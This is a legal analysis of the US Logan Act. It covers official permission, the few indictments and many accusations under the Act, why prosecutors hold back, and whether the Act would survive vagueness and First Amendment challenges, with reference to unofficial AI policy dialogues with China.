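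An American who asks for permission may not get a useful answer. In 1947 the physicist Leo Szilard wrote *To Stalin*, an open letter to the Soviet leader about the deadlock between the United States and the Soviet Union. He would have preferred to send it privately. That October he gave the attorney general a copy, argued that it touched on no specific dispute, and made a "formal request for permission or authority" in case the Act applied. He did not receive permission, so he published the letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

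In the two replies Vagts obtained, neither the Justice Department nor the State Department told Szilard whether sending the letter would be a crime. The Justice Department said that the attorney general does not advise private individuals about the criminal consequences of their acts. The State Department acknowledged his right to express his views publicly, but said that permission "would be construed as an approval of the views expressed in the letter".

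The State Department's worry also applies to modern dialogues. The more openly a government authorises a private conversation, the harder it is to deny that the participants speak for it. Officials who welcome a dialogue may therefore have good reason not to approve it in writing, which leaves the participants with less evidence of permission to show a prosecutor.

### Tractors for prisoners, 1961

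President Kennedy came close to giving public permission for the talks to free the Bay of Pigs prisoners. Castro had offered to exchange 1,200 of them for 500 tractors. In his *Statement by the President on the Tractors-for-Freedom Movement* of 24 May, Kennedy (1961) said that the US government "has not been and can not be a party to these negotiations" but should not interfere with them, and that it would offer "neither obstacles nor assistance".

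This understated the government's role. The Michigan Daily (1961) reported that, according to the White House, Kennedy had helped organise the citizens' group. In his own statement, Kennedy said he had wanted a single representative committee to lead the effort, and indicated that it could expect a tax exemption and export licences for the tractors. Eleanor Roosevelt, one of its members, wrote in a newspaper column in the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers (1961) that none of them had ignored the Logan Act and that they had consulted the government before anyone announced a reply to Castro.

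Kennedy said that the Act was "not involved" because the talks did not concern a dispute with the United States. He did not say that he was authorising them. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, gave a congressman much the same explanation on 22 June. In a memorandum of the same date about the proposed reply, Nicholas Katzenbach instead reasoned that the talks were free of legal doubt because the president had made clear he did not object.

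Katzenbach's remark is the best authority for treating a president's lack of objection as permission, and OLC cites it for that purpose. But the remark is a single sentence in internal advice about a group that the president had helped set up. It would be risky to infer that an assistant secretary's polite "no objection" also counts as permission for a group that the government knows only from an email.

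### Two senators in Havana, 1975

The other main precedent is a letter from Robert McCloskey, an assistant secretary of state, about the visit to Cuba by Senators John Sparkman and George McGovern. The Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* (2015) reprints much of it. McCloskey wrote that the executive branch had not encouraged the trip but "was fully informed of the nature and purpose of their visit" and had validated the senators' passports for travel to Cuba.

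OLC treats this as an example of permission. But the letter also relies on the senators' legislative duties, McGovern's statement to the Cubans that he had no authority to negotiate, and the exception for private injuries. It does not say which reason was enough. A private citizen could make the argument about knowledge and passports, but not the one about legislative duties. The Congressional Research Service notes that the letter does not exempt members of Congress in general.

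### When officials know and say nothing

Hemel and Posner infer from the two Cuban episodes that a contact is lawful if the current government knows its nature and purpose and acquiesces, even implicitly. They suggest that this might have been former President Jimmy Carter's best defence for meeting Syria's president and the head of Hamas in Damascus in 2008, since the Bush administration knew whom he would meet and let him travel.

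No precedent in OLC's opinion treats silence alone as permission. Kennedy made a public statement, and in 1975 the State Department validated two passports when it could have declined to. If an organiser emails the State Department's China desk about a meeting in Beijing and hears nothing, the official may approve, may disapprove but see no way to stop the trip, or may not have read the email.

Advance notice can still help. OLC says that the government must show that the defendant acted without authority, which is harder if the right official received a full description of the meeting beforehand. Notice is also evidence about intent. In August 1961, when Katzenbach denied that the committee had the intent the Act requires, he mentioned that the Cuban talks had gone ahead "with the full knowledge of the Government." Organizers of the AI dialogues who keep officials informed can make the same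 argument, provided that they describe their plans accurately. For example, an email about an academic workshop would not cover a private proposal on chip controls.

### Telling the government afterwards

Debriefing US officials afterwards cannot supply permission that was missing at the time. This is a strong inference from the text, because the offence is complete once a citizen with the necessary intent "commences" the correspondence without authority. Logan himself was poorly received when he came home and saw the secretary of state, Timothy Pickering, who told him that the French decree was illusory.

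Debriefing US officials after a meeting may lead them to approve the next one, and the participant's openness may make a prosecutor less inclined to suspect a secret bargain. But the government also learns what the participant said and to whom, so someone who fears that a conversation broke the law should see a lawyer before the debrief.

### Can one agency speak for another?

OLC accepts permission from the president, the secretary of state or "a responsible official", but does not define the last term. State Department and White House officials are the obvious candidates because they conduct diplomacy. But a Commerce Department official might encourage an American to raise chip controls with a Chinese ministry while the State Department is negotiating on the same subject. The American could argue that the official works for the president. A prosecutor could answer that the official had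 no responsibility for those negotiations, and OLC's opinion does not settle which of them would be right.

Even the State Department cannot promise that nobody will bring charges. In 1976 former President Nixon visited China as a private citizen. The US government let a Chinese aircraft land in California for the trip, and the Secret Service protected him. A senator passed on a constituent's question about the visit, and McCloskey replied for the State Department. He wrote that the department knew of no basis for thinking that Nixon had the intent the Logan Act forbids, and that the Justice Department had to decide whether anyone had broken the law. He did not argue that the government's help amounted to permission.

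The State Department can give permission, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A clear letter from the State Department would give a defendant a good defence against prosecution. The defendant may also have a constitutional defence. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out a conviction for demonstrating near a courthouse because police officials had in effect told the demonstrators that they could stand there. That case did not involve diplomacy, and it would help a defendant much less if the assurance came from an official with no responsibility for the matter.

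### After a change of president

Prosecutors have five years to bring a charge, so a meeting in December 2026 could lead to an indictment as late as December 2031, almost three years after the next presidential inauguration. Vagts worried that a new administration, "thinner skinned or harder pressed than its predecessors", might revive the Act in irritation.

Permission from a previous administration should still protect a meeting held while that administration was in office. Liability under the Act depends on whether the citizen had authority at the time of the communication, and a new president cannot change that afterward. This too is an inference, because no prosecution has tested it. A new president can withdraw permission for future meetings. Because the Act also covers a citizen who "carries on" a correspondence, participants in a long-running dialogue would then need to stop or ask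 again. Approval from a president-elect presumably does not count as permission before the inauguration, because the outgoing president still holds the executive power.

The practical difficulty is proving permission. New officials could deny that it existed or say that the participant went beyond it. They could also withdraw OLC's opinion, which takes a relaxed view of informal permission. A dated letter that names the official and describes the purpose of the meeting would protect the participant much better in these cases than the memory of an encouraging phone call with someone who has since left the government.

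## Who has been charged or threatened under the Act, and why has nobody been convicted?

Grand juries have indicted only two people under the Logan Act, a Kentucky farmer in 1803 and an American with business in Mexico in 1852. Neither case reached trial. Politicians have accused many more people of breaking the law, and officials have used it to refuse passports and to complain about foreign diplomats.

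### The farmer and the railway

A grand jury indicted Francis Flournoy under the Logan Act for a letter printed on 2 March 1803 in the *Guardian of Freedom*, a newspaper in Frankfort, Kentucky. Writing as "A Western American", he complained of oppression by "Eastern Americans" and wanted an independent western country allied with France. He thought it better "to have a friend for a master" than an enemy. He apparently fled Kentucky, and the prosecution went no further.

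Within weeks of the indictment, Harry Toulmin, a Kentucky official, told James Madison that it was a "flagrant perversion" of the Act and a worse omen for the press than the hated Sedition Act. Charles Warren, who wrote the 1915 memorandum, later wondered what "metaphysical ingenuity" had turned a letter to a newspaper into correspondence with a foreign government. OLC agrees with both men that the indictment misapplied the Act.

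The case against Jonas Phillips Levy was much stronger. The United States and Mexico had negotiated a treaty that would let a group of Americans build a railway across southern Mexico, from the Gulf to the Pacific. Levy had obtained a separate authorisation from the Mexican Congress, but it still needed President Mariano Arista's signature. In November 1851 Levy wrote to Arista, urging him to reject the treaty and warning that ratifying it would endanger his government and cause Mexico to lose territory.

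Levy had written privately to President Arista of Mexico to defeat an American treaty, which seems to satisfy every part of the offence. Daniel Webster, the secretary of state, supported the prosecution. But the prosecutors needed the letter, which was in Mexico, and they moved to dismiss the indictment after Arista refused to hand it over.

OLC dates the indictment to 1852, but the Congressional Research Service dates Levy's arrest to 1853. The earlier date is right, because one newspaper reprinted the indictment on 5 February 1852 and Webster died that October. The Congressional Research Service also describes Levy as "arrested and held to bail", a phrase that Rice traces to the New York Times of 5 February 1852.

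The Act was 53 years old when Levy was arrested. The Richmond Enquirer called the Act "an obsolete law of 1799" in its report on the arrest, and expected a North Carolina congressman to propose its repeal.

### Two near misses

Five American lawyers came close to prosecution over legal opinions they wrote in 1802, which Spain used against American claims. One of them, Edward Livingston, had objected as a congressman in 1799 that a criminal law should be clear "to the meanest capacity".

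Charles Pinckney, the American minister in Madrid, remembered a law against such conduct but could not find a copy and did not know whether it was still in force. A Senate committee decided that the lawyers had broken the law. It wanted President Jefferson to get the attorney general's opinion and, if the evidence was good enough, start a prosecution. Neither the full Senate nor Jefferson acted on the proposal. Rice thinks the lawyers' high professional standing probably protected them from prosecution.

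The closest anyone has come to a conviction under the Act was in 1950, when a court-martial convicted an American airman who had contacted the Soviet embassy in Switzerland and later tried to pass on classified information. One charge was that he had begun a correspondence with a foreign government's agency "with intent to defeat the measures of the United States". Military prosecutors copied the Logan Act's wording but brought the charge under military law, so he was not convicted under the Act. The case was also much closer to espionage than to private diplomacy.

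### Passports, envoys and warnings

The Act has been more useful to the government outside the criminal courts. When Secretary of State Robert Lansing refused passports for the Stockholm peace conference in 1917, he warned that attending would violate the Act. He did not have to prove what the would-be delegates intended. Rice points out that the refusals were aimed at violations that might never have happened.

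Officials have also cited the Act against foreign diplomats. In 1805 the State Department asked Spain to recall its minister, the Marquis de Yrujo, who had apparently tried to hire a Philadelphia newspaper editor to argue Spain's side. In 1861 Secretary of State William Seward dismissed the British consul at Charleston, Robert Bunch, after intercepting dispatches that showed Bunch's dealings with the Confederacy. Seward said Bunch was "clearly and distinctly in violation" of the Act. Seward was wrong about the law, because only an American citizen can commit the offence alone, but he could remove a consul without a conviction.

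In 1915 the American journalist James Archibald carried letters for the German and Austrian embassies, including the Austrian ambassador's proposal to stir up strikes in American factories that supported the war effort. The United States requested the ambassador's recall. According to OLC, the Justice Department considered charging Archibald under the Act, but he is not one of the two people indicted under it.

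The Act came up in court again after the State Department revoked the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's undercover sources. Agee had also reportedly advised Iran's government during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, when Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. A federal appeals court ruled that the secretary of state had no power to revoke the passport. One judge dissented, partly because he thought Agee had violated the Logan Act. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation in 1981 without discussing that argument, and Agee was never tried for violating the Act.

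Sometimes a warning was enough. In 1936 a federal prosecutor told Abe Pickus, a Cleveland oil executive, to stop telephoning world leaders to propose peace. In 1966 the New York Times reported that Martin Luther King Jr. had apparently given up a plan to write to heads of state after someone pointed out the Act. Senator George McGovern studied the Act before meeting North Vietnamese representatives in Paris in 1969, and told them that he could not negotiate. These examples, which Rice collected, suggest that the Act has deterred some careful people, although he says that it deters only the "astonishingly naïve".

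### Michael Flynn and John Kerry

Shortly before Donald Trump's first inauguration, Michael Flynn, the incoming national security adviser, had several calls with the Russian ambassador, Sergey Kislyak. Flynn advised him on how Russia should respond to new sanctions from the Obama administration. He also asked Russia to delay or vote against a UN Security Council resolution that the United States had decided not to veto.

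Obama administration officials debated whether this violated the Logan Act. They thought getting a conviction would be "daunting" after the law had gone unused for so long, and worried that a prosecution would look like political persecution. Trump's White House counsel also briefed the new president on Flynn's possible liability. In December 2017 Flynn pleaded guilty to a different offence, lying to the FBI. Rice, writing in 2018, could not tell whether the threat of a Logan Act charge had induced anyone in Trump's circle to plead guilty. Trump pardoned Flynn in November 2020.

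Even an unenforced Act can give investigators a reason to ask questions. Lying to them is a separate crime, and is much easier to prove than an intent to influence a foreign government.

John Kerry, Obama's second secretary of state, met Iran's foreign minister several times after leaving office, while Trump was abandoning the nuclear agreement Kerry had helped negotiate. Trump publicly accused him of illegal diplomacy. Geoffrey Berman, then the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, later wrote in a memoir that the Justice Department had sent the matter to his office in 2018 and pressed for an investigation. His office declined to bring charges, and so did the federal prosecutor in Maryland who received the case next.

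The Kerry affair matters more than most Logan Act accusations because a president wanted a prosecution and his Justice Department asked prosecutors to look for a case.

### Accusations against politicians and conference organisers

Most accusations under the Act are only demands that somebody else prosecute. In 1980 Ramsey Clark, a former attorney general, went to Tehran during the hostage crisis and met Iran's president. Senator Bob Dole proposed a resolution urging President Carter to have violators of the Act prosecuted, and the Senate passed a softer version. Carter said he was inclined to prosecute Clark, who had also defied a ban on travel to Iran, but no Logan Act charge followed. The previous year Carter had told journalists that he had no authority to stop Americans from meeting "with whom they choose" and did not want that authority.

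In 2015 more than 322,000 people signed a White House petition to charge the 47 Republican senators who had written to Iran's leaders. The official response did not mention the Act.

The accusations have continued. In April 2025 critics accused Senator Chris Van Hollen of violating the Act by going to El Salvador on behalf of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the United States had deported there by mistake. Representative Pramila Jayapal faced a similar accusation over Cuba in the spring of 2026. That July the Justice Department was asked in a letter to investigate the New York mayor's office over an alleged meeting with Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. Such a letter is not evidence that the meeting took place, and the Department has no duty to answer it.

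People who organise unofficial dialogues have also faced calls for prosecution, though much less often. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist, hosted the first of the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss nuclear weapons. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd urged the attorney general to prosecute Eaton after he met privately with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Eaton answered that the first day of a nuclear war would kill 75 million Americans.

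The closest precedent for a modern Track 2 organiser is from 1967. The chairman of an American non-profit had met the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, and invited him to a private peace conference. Representative Durward Hall asked why the Justice Department was not prosecuting the chairman, and a colleague wanted the department to consider doing so. At about the same time, the director of a non-profit that ran international peace conferences boasted that private people were trying "to do what governments ought to be doing", which a prosecutor could have used as a description of the offence.

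Neither Eaton nor the chairman was indicted. No think tank or dialogue organiser is known to have faced charges under the Act. The strongest official action against an unofficial conference remains the refusal of passports in 1917.

### Why prosecutors hold back

Some of the reasons are ordinary problems of proof. Most people who meet foreign officials can plausibly say they went to listen. The best evidence may be in a foreign ministry's files, as it was in Levy's case, and the best witness may be a diplomat with immunity. American intelligence agencies may have recorded the conversation, but using the recording in court could reveal how they got it.

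Doubt about the Act's constitutionality is another likely reason, according to the Congressional Research Service. Rice thinks this doubt has mattered little, because no administration has publicly given it as a reason for leniency. But he also argues that presidents want the Act to keep frightening people. An administration that thought the law was unconstitutional would therefore have a good reason not to say so, which makes its silence weak evidence of what its lawyers believed.

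The political reasons for not prosecuting are better documented. In 1947 President Truman's advisers decided that acting against Henry Wallace, a former vice president who was criticising American policy in Europe, would only give him more publicity. In 1966 an official said that three antiwar activists who had visited Hanoi wanted to be martyrs and "we are not going to oblige".

Both parties have had enough unofficial contacts with foreign governments that a president who brings a case also risks questions about his own side. Candidates and their advisers often talk to foreign governments before an election or during a transition, and former presidents do so after leaving office. In 1968, Richard Nixon used an intermediary to encourage South Vietnam's president to stay away from peace talks until after the election. Four years later, when Nixon was president, Republicans demanded that his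 opponents be charged for meeting North Vietnamese officials.

Presidents also find private envoys useful. A trial would require both sides to establish exactly what the White House knew and approved, and a government using an unofficial channel usually wants to hide that.

Finally, it has never been clear whose job it is to start a case. Attorney General Harry Daugherty said in 1922 that the Justice Department normally acted only when the State Department asked. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said in 1950 that prosecution was a matter for the Justice Department. During the 1972 Republican convention, both departments disclaimed responsibility for the same accusations. A Justice Department spokesman said "we don't deal in foreign affairs", and the State Department said enforcement was not its business.

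### How inaction accumulates

Rice calls the result "nonenforcement by accretion". Each administration found some reason not to prosecute the case in front of it, though no president ever announced that the government would stop enforcing the Logan Act. Each decision made the next prosecution harder to justify, because the new defendant could ask why so many others had not been prosecuted. Rice argues that after two centuries, the first person to face a full prosecution would have good grounds to call it arbitrary and unfair.

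He thinks this is worse for Congress than an open policy of leniency. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and an announced policy at least gives people something to challenge. With the Logan Act, people have no single decision to challenge and no one president to blame.

Rice's account explains the pattern well, but he probably overstates how many crimes the government has ignored. Some of his examples involve trips that the administration knew about and tolerated, and on OLC's reading of the Act, some of the travelers may have had permission. Other examples did not clearly concern a dispute between governments. In these cases, the government may have applied the Act correctly by declining to prosecute.

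The lack of enforcement also helps explain why the law survives. If prosecutors regularly used it against senators and peace activists, Congress would have a strong reason to repeal or rewrite it. Because they don't, a legislator who proposes repeal gets little credit and risks looking soft on people who undermine the president.

The best chance to repeal the Act came in the late 1970s, when Congress was revising the federal criminal code and the Justice Department supported repeal. A department official wrote in 1978 that he saw "no irreparable injury" from the failure to prosecute. Senator Edward Kennedy compared the Act to an old law against seducing female passengers on ships. Senator James Allen objected that without it every man and woman in the country "would be a secretary of state". The Senate restored the Act to the bill, but the bill then lapsed.

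Members of Congress have introduced other repeal bills since, but none has passed. The most recent one OLC lists is from 2020. In 2016, a Democratic congressman instead proposed a bill to make clear that the Act covers presidents-elect.

### Would the record stop a test case?

Disuse alone probably does not prevent a prosecution under the Act. In OLC's view, which federal prosecutors follow, a failure to enforce a statute does not repeal it. Whether a court would accept long disuse as a defence is a separate question. Rice wrote in 2018 that the burden of justifying a first prosecution had become "virtually insurmountable". OLC's 2020 opinion eased that burden a little by giving prosecutors a detailed reading of the offence.

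The Kerry affair is the best evidence of prosecutors' restraint. By Berman's account, two federal prosecutors' offices declined to charge Kerry even though the president had publicly accused him. But this depended on the prosecutors' judgement, and a later administration could choose prosecutors more willing to bring charges. That administration would still need a grand jury to indict, a judge to let the case proceed, and a jury to convict.

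The political reasons for restraint also protect prominent people much better than obscure ones. Charging a former secretary of state would dominate the news and invite retaliation when the other party returned to power. A little-known think tank researcher has no party to retaliate on her behalf and may not be famous enough to become a martyr. Officials might consider her too unimportant to charge, but a government that mainly wanted a precedent could see her obscurity as an advantage.

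Such a government would look for a clear written message, sent without permission, that urged a hostile state to resist a specific American policy. Levy's letter fitted that description, but he escaped conviction because the only available copy was in Mexico. Today a prosecutor with a warrant could get such a message from the sender's email provider.

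## Would the Logan Act survive a challenge in court?

A defendant charged under the Logan Act would almost certainly ask the judge to dismiss the case on constitutional grounds. No court has decided whether the Act is constitutional. The defence could argue that the Act has lapsed through disuse, that it is too vague to enforce, or that it punishes speech the First Amendment protects. The free-speech argument is much stronger than the argument from disuse, which is weak, but it is more likely to protect a particular defendant than to invalidate the whole Act.

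### Disuse

American federal courts generally do not recognise desuetude, the principle in some legal systems that a law lapses if the authorities ignore it for long enough. In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the Supreme Court let Washington, D.C., prosecute a restaurant for refusing to serve black customers, under a local law from the 1870s that the city had not enforced for decades. The Court said that only a legislature can repeal a law, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel relies on that decision.

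Judge Herlands reached the same conclusion about the Logan Act itself in *Waldron*, the 1964 case about Iranian oil. Three years later, in *United States v. Elliott*, a defendant argued that another old foreign-relations crime had lapsed. The same New York court cited Herlands and held that "non-use alone does not abrogate a statute".

In 1990, a federal appeals court said that the sudden revival of a "long forgotten law carrying harsh penalties" might possibly allow a defence of desuetude (the lapse of a law through long disuse), but only in an extreme case. The Logan Act is a poor candidate for this defence because politicians have never forgotten it.

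Rice's complaint about unfairness doesn't depend on the Act having lapsed. He compares a first prosecution to a 2012 Supreme Court case in which a government agency announced a new reading of a law after "a very lengthy period of conspicuous inaction". The Court thought this could unfairly surprise people who had relied on the old practice. But that case concerned overtime pay, and the agency had changed its interpretation, whereas a Logan Act defendant would have to claim surprise at a law whose text has hardly changed since 1799.

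A Logan Act defendant could also argue that the government had singled her out, but that is difficult to prove. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the government had prosecuted only men who reported themselves for not registering for the draft or were reported by others. The Supreme Court upheld this policy even though it fell mostly on vocal opponents of the draft. The defendant would need evidence that prosecutors chose her because of her opinions, not just that they had ignored other violators.

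People have also long doubted whether Congress had the power to pass the Act. OLC itself remarked in 2001 that this was "unclear". In 2020 it answered that the Constitution lets Congress make laws that help the other branches use their powers, and that the Act helps the president conduct diplomacy. This is probably right, so a defendant would do better to concentrate on vagueness and free speech.

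### Vagueness

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process forbids criminal laws so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what they prohibit, or that officials can enforce them arbitrarily. Albert Gallatin made both complaints in the House in 1799. He said the bill's general wording would catch acts that nobody ought to punish and would leave judges to "explain and define the law as they please".

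*Waldron* is the only case in which a federal judge has expressed serious doubt about the Act's constitutionality. Gerald Waldron brought an antitrust claim against the oil companies, which asked the court to reject it without a trial. They accused him of committing five federal crimes to get his contract, including violating the Logan Act.

Herlands refused to do so on that ground, partly because Waldron's intent was a disputed question of fact. He added that the Act's use of "defeat" and "measures" raised a "doubtful question" about its constitutionality, since neither word had a settled legal definition. He cited the Sixth Amendment, which entitles defendants to know what they are accused of, although courts now usually treat vagueness as a Fifth Amendment problem. Because he could reject the companies' argument on other grounds, he left the constitutional question open, so his doubts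 do not bind other judges.

OLC answers that "defeat" and "measures" both appear in other criminal laws. For instance, it is a crime to hide property with intent to "defeat" the provisions of the bankruptcy code. A person accused of that crime can look up the provisions, but nobody publishes a list of the "measures of the United States", which OLC reads to include policies and positions as well as laws.

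OLC's better answer is that the Logan Act requires intent, which the Supreme Court has often said makes a law less vague. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Court upheld part of the Espionage Act for this reason. Defendants had to have intended defence information to be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to believe it would be, and the Court thought this showed bad faith. OLC concedes that the Logan Act may not always require bad faith.

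The intent requirement protects someone who makes a stray remark at dinner. It offers less protection to the AI researcher in Beijing, who wants China to accept the American proposal on incident reports. She may not know whether diplomats have discussed the proposal enough to make it a "dispute". If the negotiations are confidential, the government may be keeping secret the fact that makes her conversation criminal. Law review articles by Detlev Vagts in 1966, Curtis Simpson in 1980 and Kevin Kearney in 1987 criticised the Act as vague, and Noah Feldman argued in a 2017 column that it was too vague to use against Michael Flynn or anybody else. The problem of secret negotiations seems to be the best argument for their view.

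A court probably wouldn't strike down the Act just because it is unclear in some cases, since a law can survive that if its central meaning is clear. Jonas Levy's letter urging Mexico's president to reject an American treaty was an attempt to defeat a US measure under almost any definition. Someone who did the same thing could not defend themselves by arguing that the Act is unclear in other cases.

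A judge worried about vagueness would also try to interpret the Act more narrowly before striking it down. Hemel and Posner proposed their limits on the Act with this in mind. OLC's broader reading lets prosecutors charge more conduct but makes the Act harder to defend.

### How closely would a court examine the Act?

Courts usually apply their most demanding test, "strict scrutiny", to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and most laws subjected to this test fail. Courts apply an easier test to laws that regulate conduct and only incidentally affect speech.

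Whether a conversation violates the Logan Act depends on what the American says. Discussing football with a Chinese official is legal, for example. A prosecutor would say that the Act regulates the conduct of unauthorised diplomacy, but diplomacy consists largely of talking. Michael Ramsey, a law professor who wrote an introduction to the Act for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, thinks the Act appears to restrict speech based on its content, but that the government's interest in protecting diplomacy might justify the restriction.

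The part of the Act about defeating US measures bars an American from urging Beijing to obstruct a US policy, but not from urging it to cooperate with that policy. A defendant could also argue that this punishes one side of an argument, which courts dislike even more than a ban on a whole subject. On OLC's reading, the part about disputes is more neutral because it covers people on either side.

OLC maintains that the Act would survive strict scrutiny. The easier half of the test is showing that the government's interest is important enough. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court recognised the president's "unique role in communicating with foreign governments", and a judge would probably accept that protecting this role meets that requirement.

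The harder question is whether a ban on private conversations with foreign officials is narrow enough. OLC stresses that the Act does not restrict public speech. Hemel and Posner similarly argue that Trump's transition team could have told reporters it hoped Russia would veto the UN resolution without violating the Act.

Publishing an article is a poor substitute for the frank exchange of unofficial dialogues, though. Congress could also protect the president's role with narrower laws. It could punish citizens who falsely claim to represent the United States or who secretly promise a foreign government something in return for its cooperation, or require people to report certain meetings to the State Department. OLC's opinion doesn't discuss these alternatives, and a court applying strict scrutiny would ask why they were inadequate.

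The Logan Act apparently kept Martin Luther King Jr. and Leo Szilard from writing to foreign leaders. Hemel and Posner were therefore too optimistic when they wrote in 2017 that the Act had not chilled free speech in its first 218 years.

### Teaching peaceful methods to terrorist groups

OLC relies most on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The case concerned a law that makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign organisation that the secretary of state has listed as terrorist. Material support includes money and weapons, but also training, expert advice, services and personnel.

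Two American citizens and six American organisations challenged the law. The plaintiffs were the Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group; its president, a retired administrative law judge; a Tamil doctor born in Sri Lanka; and five non-profits that served people of Tamil descent. They wanted to support the lawful activities of two listed groups: the PKK, which sought a Kurdish state in Turkey, and the Tamil Tigers, who sought a separate state in Sri Lanka. Both groups did political and humanitarian work but had also carried out many terrorist attacks, some of which harmed Americans.

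The plaintiffs proposed to teach PKK members how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations and other bodies for relief. They also wanted to offer legal expertise for peace negotiations and to campaign for Kurds and Tamils. They sued in 1998 because they feared prosecution.

The challengers lost 6–3 after twelve years of litigation. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law was clear enough as applied to their planned activities, since most were plainly "training" or "expert advice". The requirement that a person act knowingly further reduced any vagueness.

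On free speech, the Court rejected the government's claim that the law regulated only conduct. Whether the plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on what they wanted to say, so the Court applied a more demanding test, but the government still won. The Court accepted that even well-meant help could free a group's resources for violence, make the group look more legitimate, and strain relations with allies that were fighting it. It gave considerable weight to the judgement of Congress and the executive on these risks.

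The Court also said that the plaintiffs could still say or write anything they wished about the PKK, and even argue its case before the United Nations, if they acted independently. The law applied only to support given to a listed group, under its direction, or in coordination with it.

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor. He wasn't convinced that teaching people to petition the United Nations would help them commit terrorism. When the support was peaceful political speech, he wanted prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew or intended that it would assist terrorist acts.

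According to a FindLaw commentary, the decision retreated from decades of free-speech law. The commentary quoted a brief about a hypothetical human rights organisation that writes a report on the Tigers' use of child soldiers, with detailed advice on how to stop. The brief argued that the report could not lose its constitutional protection merely because the organisation sent it to the Tigers instead of a newspaper's editorial board. An American who sends a policy proposal to a foreign ministry could make almost the same argument against the Logan Act.

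### Is a foreign government like a terrorist group?

OLC argues that the Logan Act draws the same line as the material-support law. Citizens may speak independently about foreign policy, but Congress can restrict what they say directly to certain foreigners. The comparison helps the government in one respect, because the Humanitarian Law Project lost even though it wanted to replace violence with negotiation. A Track 2 participant therefore cannot expect to win simply because her purpose is peaceful.

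But the material-support law applies only to organisations that the secretary of state has added to a list. An organisation can ask a court to review its listing, and anyone can check the list before a meeting. The Logan Act covers every foreign government, including those of Canada and Japan. An American who urged Canadian officials to give way in a trade dispute would face the same prohibition as one who urged Iranian officials to hide nuclear equipment.

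The dangers are also very different. Congress had concluded that the listed groups were so involved in violence that any contribution to them helped further it. The Logan Act addresses the danger that a private conversation will confuse or weaken American diplomacy. That harm can be serious, as it was when Richard Nixon encouraged South Vietnam to avoid peace talks in 1968. But it is hard to believe that every scholar's conversation with a friendly government causes it.

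OLC says that courts should accept the judgement of Congress and the executive here too. But Congress made its original judgement in January 1799, six months after it passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government. That makes its judgement a poor guide to what the First Amendment now allows. Courts developed nearly all of modern First and Fifth Amendment law much later, and Steve Vladeck has suggested that this law largely explains why nobody enforces the Logan Act.

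The Logan Act is aimed at communication itself, usually an attempt to persuade, while the material-support law forbids many kinds of help, including speech that provides a service such as training. But the Logan Act requires a more specific intent. A defendant must want to influence a dispute or defeat a measure, whereas a person can violate the material-support law without wanting to further terrorism.

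The 2010 decision said the plaintiffs were free to argue the PKK's case before the United Nations. This is awkward for OLC because it might imply that citizens have a right to lobby foreign diplomats. OLC replies that the Court was only describing what the material-support law did not prohibit, not saying that Congress could never restrict diplomatic activity. That is a fair reading, but the Court was just as careful to limit its approval, and warned that other laws on speech and terrorism might not survive. *Humanitarian Law Project* therefore doesn't settle whether a law about ordinary diplomacy would survive.

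The other precedents OLC cites are less similar to the Logan Act. Courts have upheld the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), but it mainly requires people who work for foreign principals to disclose their work, and does not stop them from speaking. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation of Philip Agee's passport, but he was exposing undercover intelligence sources. These cases show that the government has more power over speech when foreign relations are involved, but not that it can imprison a citizen for giving a foreign official her honest opinion about a treaty.

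### The Justice Department in 1978 and 2020

The Justice Department was once much less confident about the Act. In June 1978 an official on its criminal-code task force told Representative Paul Simon that the Act was "quite possibly unconstitutional". The official added that the task force had "undertaken no exhaustive analysis" because it supported repeal on policy grounds.

OLC's 2020 opinion is far more thorough than the 1978 letter and deserves more weight as legal analysis. But the two were also written for different purposes. In 1978 the department was explaining why it could do without the Act, so it had no reason to defend it. In 2020 OLC was answering the attorney general's question about whether a law that protects the president's power was valid. A defendant could quote the 1978 letter to show that the department had shared her doubts, but the judge would have to decide independently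 of both documents whether the Act is valid.

### The whole Act or one defendant?

OLC's conclusion also covers only a facial challenge, in which a defendant asks the court to strike down the Act as a whole. OLC expressly left open an as-applied challenge, in which the defendant argues that the Constitution protects what she did, even if the Act can validly be applied in other cases.

A facial challenge would be difficult. Even under the more generous rule for free-speech cases, the defendant must show that the Act reaches a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it can legitimately punish. The government would offer examples of punishable conduct, such as a presidential candidate secretly promising a hostile state better terms after the election. The court could also interpret the Act narrowly enough to make it constitutional. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme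 Court upheld a law against encouraging illegal immigration by reading "encourages or induces" in a narrow criminal-law sense.

Hemel and Posner, who defend the Act, accept that an as-applied challenge might succeed. The Supreme Court also considered an as-applied challenge in *Humanitarian Law Project*. Robert Chesney explains in *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder* that the majority focused on the specific things the plaintiffs wanted to do.

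The facts would favor a Track 2 scholar in such a challenge. She holds no office, can offer a foreign government only her opinion, and can show that she told everyone she spoke only for herself. If the Beijing researcher were charged for urging China to accept the American proposal, prosecutors would have to explain why imprisoning her was necessary to protect American diplomacy, when she could lawfully have published the same advice in a Chinese newspaper. They could argue that China might mistake a private message for a signal from Washington, but her disclaimer would weaken that argument. It would be weaker still if American officials had known about the meeting and had not objected.

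Her defence would be much weaker if she had carried a secret offer from an opposition politician or explained how to evade the chip controls. In the second case, the government could argue that it was punishing her for helping someone commit a crime, and courts give little protection to speech that does that.

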